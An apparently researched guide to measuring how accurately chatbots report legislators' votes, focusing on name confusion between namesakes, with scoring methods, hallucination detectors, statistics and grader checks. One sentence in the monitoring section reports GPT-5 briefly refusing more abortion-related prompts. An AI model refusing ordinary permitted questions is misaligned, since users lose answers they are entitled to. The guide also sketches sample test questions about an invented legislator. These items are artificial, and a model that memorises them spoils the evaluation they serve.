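Researchers could test whether shared names lead to chatbot errors by comparing legislators in pairs. One legislator in each pair would share a name with another politician, and the other would have a name that no other politician seems to use. The two should be about equally prominent, belong to the same chamber and party, and have served at about the same time. If a chatbot made more errors about the legislators with namesakes, obscurity or party would be unlikely to explain the difference.

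Prominence is the hardest of these to match. Wikipedia page views are a convenient measure, but a page about an obscure Mike Rogers also gets visits from readers looking for a famous one. Counting news stories that contain the name would have the same problem, so researchers should count only stories that also mention the legislator's state or district.

Political position is easier to match, at least for Congress. *Member Ideology* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2021), part of the Voteview database, describes a score for each member that people often read as how liberal or conservative the member is on economic issues. Two members with similar scores have usually voted alike, so a guess based on their politics should be right about equally often for both.

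### Matching votes to people

The reference answers (the correct answers used for scoring) should come from official roll calls or Voteview. Researchers should link votes to members by identification number, never by name, because a program that searches the records for "Mike Rogers" can confuse members who share that name, just as a chatbot can.

Two numbering systems identify members of Congress. Voteview gives each member an ICPSR number, named after the research consortium that distributed the early data. According to *Roll Call Votes*, a software developer's notes on the data, the House Clerk's files use the format of the Bioguide ID, the number in Congress's biographical directory.

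One person can have more than one ICPSR number, because Voteview sometimes creates a new one when a member reappears in a different role. The numbers can also be wrong. ICPSR's *United States Congressional Roll Call Voting Records, 1789-1990* corrected discrepancies in members' numbers and parties from an earlier version. Researchers should therefore compare a sample of their reference answers with the original voting lists.

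Voteview also records more than "for" and "against", and *Members' Votes* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2021) lists ten codes. Code 1 means yea, 6 means nay, 9 means the member didn't vote, and 0 means the person wasn't a member of the chamber at the time. Codes 2 to 5 cover members who paired with an opponent or only announced a position. A program that counts these codes as votes could mark a chatbot wrong for correctly reporting that the member cast none.

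### Choosing the votes

A random sample of votes would be too easy, because a chatbot could get most of them right by guessing from the politician's party. The test needs several kinds of question.

| Subject of the question | Correct answer | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| A vote with the party | The recorded vote | Shows how the chatbot does on ordinary votes |
| A vote against the party | The recorded vote | A party-line guess is always wrong |
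| A vote that split two namesakes | The recorded vote | Confusing the two changes the answer |
| A vote the member missed | The member didn't vote | Shows whether the chatbot treats absence as opposition |
| A vote outside the member's years in office | The member wasn't in office | Catches inventions and namesakes' votes |
| A vote that never took place | There was no such vote | Catches inventions |
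| A person who doesn't exist | No record of this person | Catches inventions |

To catch confused names, a test needs votes on which the two namesakes differed. If both congressmen named Mike Rogers had voted for the 2008 bank rescue, a chatbot that looked up the wrong one would still have given the right answer, and the test would have missed the mistake.

Voteview can help researchers find surprising votes. For each vote a member casts, it uses a model of the member's overall record to estimate the probability that they would vote that way. A chatbot is unlikely to guess a vote with a low probability.

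A name invented for a test may belong to a real councillor somewhere, so researchers should search for each one before using it. They should also give the invented person a specific district and term, then check the official list of members to confirm that nobody of that name held the seat.

### Asking each question three ways

Each question should appear in three versions, in separate chats:

1. The bare name: "How did Representative Mike Rogers vote on the bank rescue bill on 3 October 2008?"
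2. The name and district: "How did Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan's 8th district vote" on the same bill?
3. The name, district and an identifying detail, such as "who later chaired the House Intelligence Committee".

The name alone fits two men who were both in the House that day. A good answer would ask which one the voter means, or give both votes and say whose they are. If the chatbot describes only one man, researchers should record which one, but it would be unfair for them to count the answer as wrong merely because they had the other in mind.

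Once the question includes the district, there is only one right person, and each answer falls into one of four groups:

- Right: the correct vote by the correct person, or a correct statement that the vote or person doesn't exist.
- Wrong person: the answer contains something that is true of a namesake but not of the person in the question.
- Wrong: any other false answer.
- Abstained: the chatbot says that it doesn't know or couldn't find the answer.

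Researchers will probably undercount wrong-person answers. When a chatbot wrongly says "He voted for it," they can't tell from that sentence alone whether it described a namesake's vote or just guessed. Comparing error rates within the pairs provides a second estimate. If a chatbot is wrong about 16% of votes by legislators with namesakes and 10% of votes by their partners, the shared name accounts for about six errors in every 100 answers about the first group, provided the pairs are well matched.

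Researchers can also use the partners to check whether adding the district helps for some other reason. For example, a longer question may make a chatbot more likely to search the web. If adding the district reduced errors by eight percentage points for legislators with namesakes and by three for their partners, only about five points of the improvement would come from telling namesakes apart.

### Comparing the chatbot with a party-line guess

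Suppose the test contains 200 votes with the party and 100 against it. A rule that always guesses the party line would get 200 of the 300 right, or 67%. A chatbot that got 180 of the votes with the party and 30 of the votes against it right would score 70%, which looks slightly better.

On a realistic mixture of votes, the same chatbot would do worse than the rule. If members vote with their party 95% of the time, the guess is right 95% of the time. The chatbot would be right on 90% of ordinary votes and 30% of rebellions, which gives

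0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

Researchers should therefore report party-line votes and rebellions separately. The 30% score on rebellions is the more interesting result, since always guessing the party line would get every rebellion wrong. Combining the two scores into a single figure requires an assumption about how often voters ask about rebellions, which nobody seems to have measured.

### Scoring longer answers

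Chatbots often add a biography or an explanation when they report a vote, and a single score of right or wrong hides errors in these details. FActScore measures the share of an answer's individual facts that a source supports. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) average this share over all the answers in which the model did not abstain. A model could therefore score well by answering only easy questions or by writing very little. The researchers recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

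FActScore also gives every fact equal weight. In an answer about a vote, "he is a Republican" counts as much as the vote itself, so researchers should score the vote separately.

D-FActScore, which checks all the facts about one apparent person against a single real person, catches merged biographies but can miss a complete mix-up. Suppose a voter asks about Mike Rogers of Michigan and gets one of these two answers:

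- Merged: "Rogers is a Republican from Alabama and a former FBI agent. He voted against the bank rescue."
- Swapped: "Rogers is a Republican from Alabama. He has served since 2003 and voted for the bank rescue."

Each answer contains four facts. The last row of the table gives the share of these facts that are true of the Michigan congressman.

| Measure | Merged answer | Swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
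| FActScore | 100% | 100% |
| D-FActScore | 75% | 100% |
| Facts true of the person in the question | 75% | 25% |

The swapped answer gets a perfect D-FActScore because it accurately describes one real person. Chiang and Lee designed the measure for requests that gave only a name, where an answer about any person with that name would be acceptable. For questions that identify the legislator, researchers should specify the right person in advance by identification number and use the measure in the last row.

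### Looking for answers that change

Researchers can look for signs that a model is guessing even when they have no reference answer. They ask it the same question many times and measure how much the answers disagree. This is useful for questions about speeches or donations in legislatures whose records are hard to search.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compared each sentence of an answer with 20 further answers to the same request. In one version of the method, a language model judged whether each new answer supported the sentence. The sentence's score was the average of these judgments, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 14 of the 20 answers did not support "Holloway voted against the bill" and six did, the sentence would score 14/20, or 0.7. A high score suggests that the statement is made up.

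Semantic entropy measures disagreement over a whole set of answers. A program first groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "she opposed it" and "she voted no" count as the same answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. With six answers of "for", three of "against" and one of "absent", the sum is

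−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The table shows some possible results for a vote that the invented Representative Holloway really cast in favour.

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 for | 0 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.69 |
| 6 for, 3 against, 1 absent | 0.90 |
| 10 against | 0 |

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also describe a version that uses the model's own probabilities, but counting answers worked about as well and can be done with any chatbot. They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, it rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, and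 so rated a correct answer as uncertain.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of these methods, which is that ten identical wrong answers have the same entropy as ten identical right ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting these errors, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts.

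Party-line guesses are likely to be errors of this kind. A model that strongly links a Republican's name with Republican positions may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked about a vote that member cast against the party. Name confusion could also produce the same error each time if the model always answers about the more famous person with that name.

A second model can catch some of the errors that a first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the science and trivia questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. But two chatbots that both guess a politician's vote from their party would agree on a wrong answer much more often, so a test of voting records still needs the official list.

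### How many questions to ask

Suppose a chatbot gives 30 wrong answers to 300 questions. Its error rate in the test is 10%, but another 300 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a good way to show this uncertainty. If p is the error rate in the test, n the number of answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

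For 30 errors in 300 answers, this gives about 7.1% to 13.9%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and rare errors. If a chatbot made no errors in 30 answers, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the chatbot is never wrong, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 11.4%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the familiar formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for answers that are either right or wrong.

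Comparing two groups takes more questions than measuring one. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for ordinary legislators and 16% for those with namesakes. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, called 80% power. The number of independent questions needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

With only 300 questions per group, the test would miss the difference about two times in five. If the error rate for legislators with namesakes were 25%, the difference would be larger, and about 100 questions per group would be enough to detect it.

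### Why repeated answers count for less

Asking 300 questions five times each produces 1,500 answers, but they are not independent. If a researcher treated them as independent, an error rate of 10% would have an interval of about 8.6% to 11.6%. If the chatbot gave the same answer to a question every time, the 1,200 repeat answers would add no information, and the correct interval would be the one for 300 answers, 7.1% to 13.9%.

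Repeating questions makes results more precise when answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against steadying the answers by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random they are, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

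Several questions about the same legislator are not independent either, since a chatbot that confuses Mike Rogers with someone else may get all of them wrong. With m questions per legislator and a correlation of r between their results, the required number of answers grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r

With five questions per legislator and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. Each group then needs about 1,080 questions instead of 490, spread over 216 legislators. Finding that many legislators with namesakes would be difficult in Congress alone, so the test would probably have to include former members and state legislators.

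A method called the cluster bootstrap can then produce accurate intervals. The program draws legislators at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers about each one and recalculates the error rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, allowing for repeated trials made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

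Researchers can recover some precision by comparing answers to two versions of the same question. Suppose a chatbot gets 48 of 300 votes wrong when the question includes the district, and 30 wrong when it also includes an identifying detail. The added detail corrects 25 answers and makes 7 correct ones wrong. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that includes McNemar's test, which uses only those 32 changed answers. If the detail made no difference and the questions were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

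Tests that compare many chatbots need a further correction, because some differences will look convincing by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions and found that, after allowing for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Researchers using 300 questions should be much more cautious about naming the most accurate chatbot.

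### Testing apps and controlling the search

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 study of voting procedures describes its limitations clearly enough to help other researchers. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they warn that small differences between models are only indicative. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the apps' election safeguards. They entered the prompts for Meta AI by hand and could not be sure that its reset command fully cleared earlier questions.

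The interface can greatly change the results. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective behaviour by chatbots in a single scenario, Claude showed one behaviour much more often through the developer interface (95% interval 70% to 95%) than in the consumer interface (7% to 34%). A test of voting records should therefore ask at least some questions in the consumer apps, using new accounts with no saved notes, and report those results separately.

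Testing chatbot apps shows researchers the answers voters get, but rarely why an answer is wrong. Hagar's TRACE software, which he used to study saved notes about users, is better for finding causes because a researcher can give every model the same fixed search results, then change one component at a time.

To test for name confusion, a researcher could include one page about each Mike Rogers in the fixed search results. If the model still confused the two men, the fault would lie in how it read or combined the pages. In a second condition, the researcher could remove the page about the right man and see whether the model declined to answer or used the other man's record. A third condition, with a live search, would show how often the search returns the right page.

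TRACE logs the full text sent to the model before each step, along with every search and the pages it returned. These logs would show, for example, whether the model had added "Alabama" to a search about the Michigan congressman. Hagar notes that the software doesn't reproduce commercial products, so its results may not carry over to them. The two kinds of test work best together, because researchers can use the apps to measure how often errors happen and the controlled runs to find where they begin.

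### Allowing for model updates

A developer may change a chatbot halfway through a test. If researchers asked all the bare-name questions one week and all the district questions the next, they could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of mentioning the district. TRACE can run the conditions in random order to reduce this risk. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, since these may differ.

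Test results also go out of date quickly. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring instead of single audits, and run a system called AI Watchman that sends models the same questions every week. In September 2025 it recorded that GPT-5 was refusing more prompts about abortion, but the increase disappeared a week later. Researchers running a single test could easily have missed the change or mistaken it for the model's normal behaviour.

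Repeating a whole test of voting records every week would be expensive, so researchers could repeat a fixed subset of the questions. Fifty questions would reveal only large changes, because five errors in 50 answers give an interval of about 4% to 21% for the error rate. Researchers can also run the same condition twice under different labels, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. If such pairs of runs show significant differences more often than chance would predict, the method overstates the precision of its results.

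### Checking automated graders

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. It should have a narrow task, such as extracting the person, bill, date and vote from each answer. Ordinary software can then compare these details with the official record. A model that judges whether an answer is true may rely on what it learned in training, which can be wrong.

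People should still score a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. Chiang and Lee's automated version of D-FActScore ranked three models in the same order as human annotators, but it scored Llama 2 13B at 86.4%, while the humans scored it at 78.4%. The sample also has to be large enough. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used a language model to score answers to misleading questions and checked 5% of them by hand, or about 30 answers. Even if a grader gets all 30 right, its true accuracy could be as low as 89%.

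If the human checks reveal how often the grader errs, researchers can correct the result. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 4% of right answers as wrong, and it reports an error rate of 12%. The corrected rate is

(12% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) ≈ 9.3%

This works only if the grader is equally reliable for all the groups being compared. A grader that misses wrong-person answers would hide the effect researchers are testing for, so the human-checked sample should include plenty of legislators with namesakes.

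### Publishing the results

Other researchers can check a test only if they can see the exact prompts, the full answers with their dates and links, the reference answers with identification numbers, and the grader's instructions. The saved answers matter most, because nobody can ask an old version of ChatGPT the same question again. They also let others apply new measures, such as counting answers about the wrong person in a test that recorded only whether answers were right or wrong.

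Publishing everything at once would spoil the test for future use. Developers may train new models on the published answers, and chatbots may find them when they search the web. Researchers could hold back some of the questions for later tests and release those once they have new ones to replace them.

A page that says how an invented legislator voted could turn up in a search and become a chatbot's source. Researchers should put questions about invented legislators in a file that search engines don't index, and state next to each name that the person doesn't exist.
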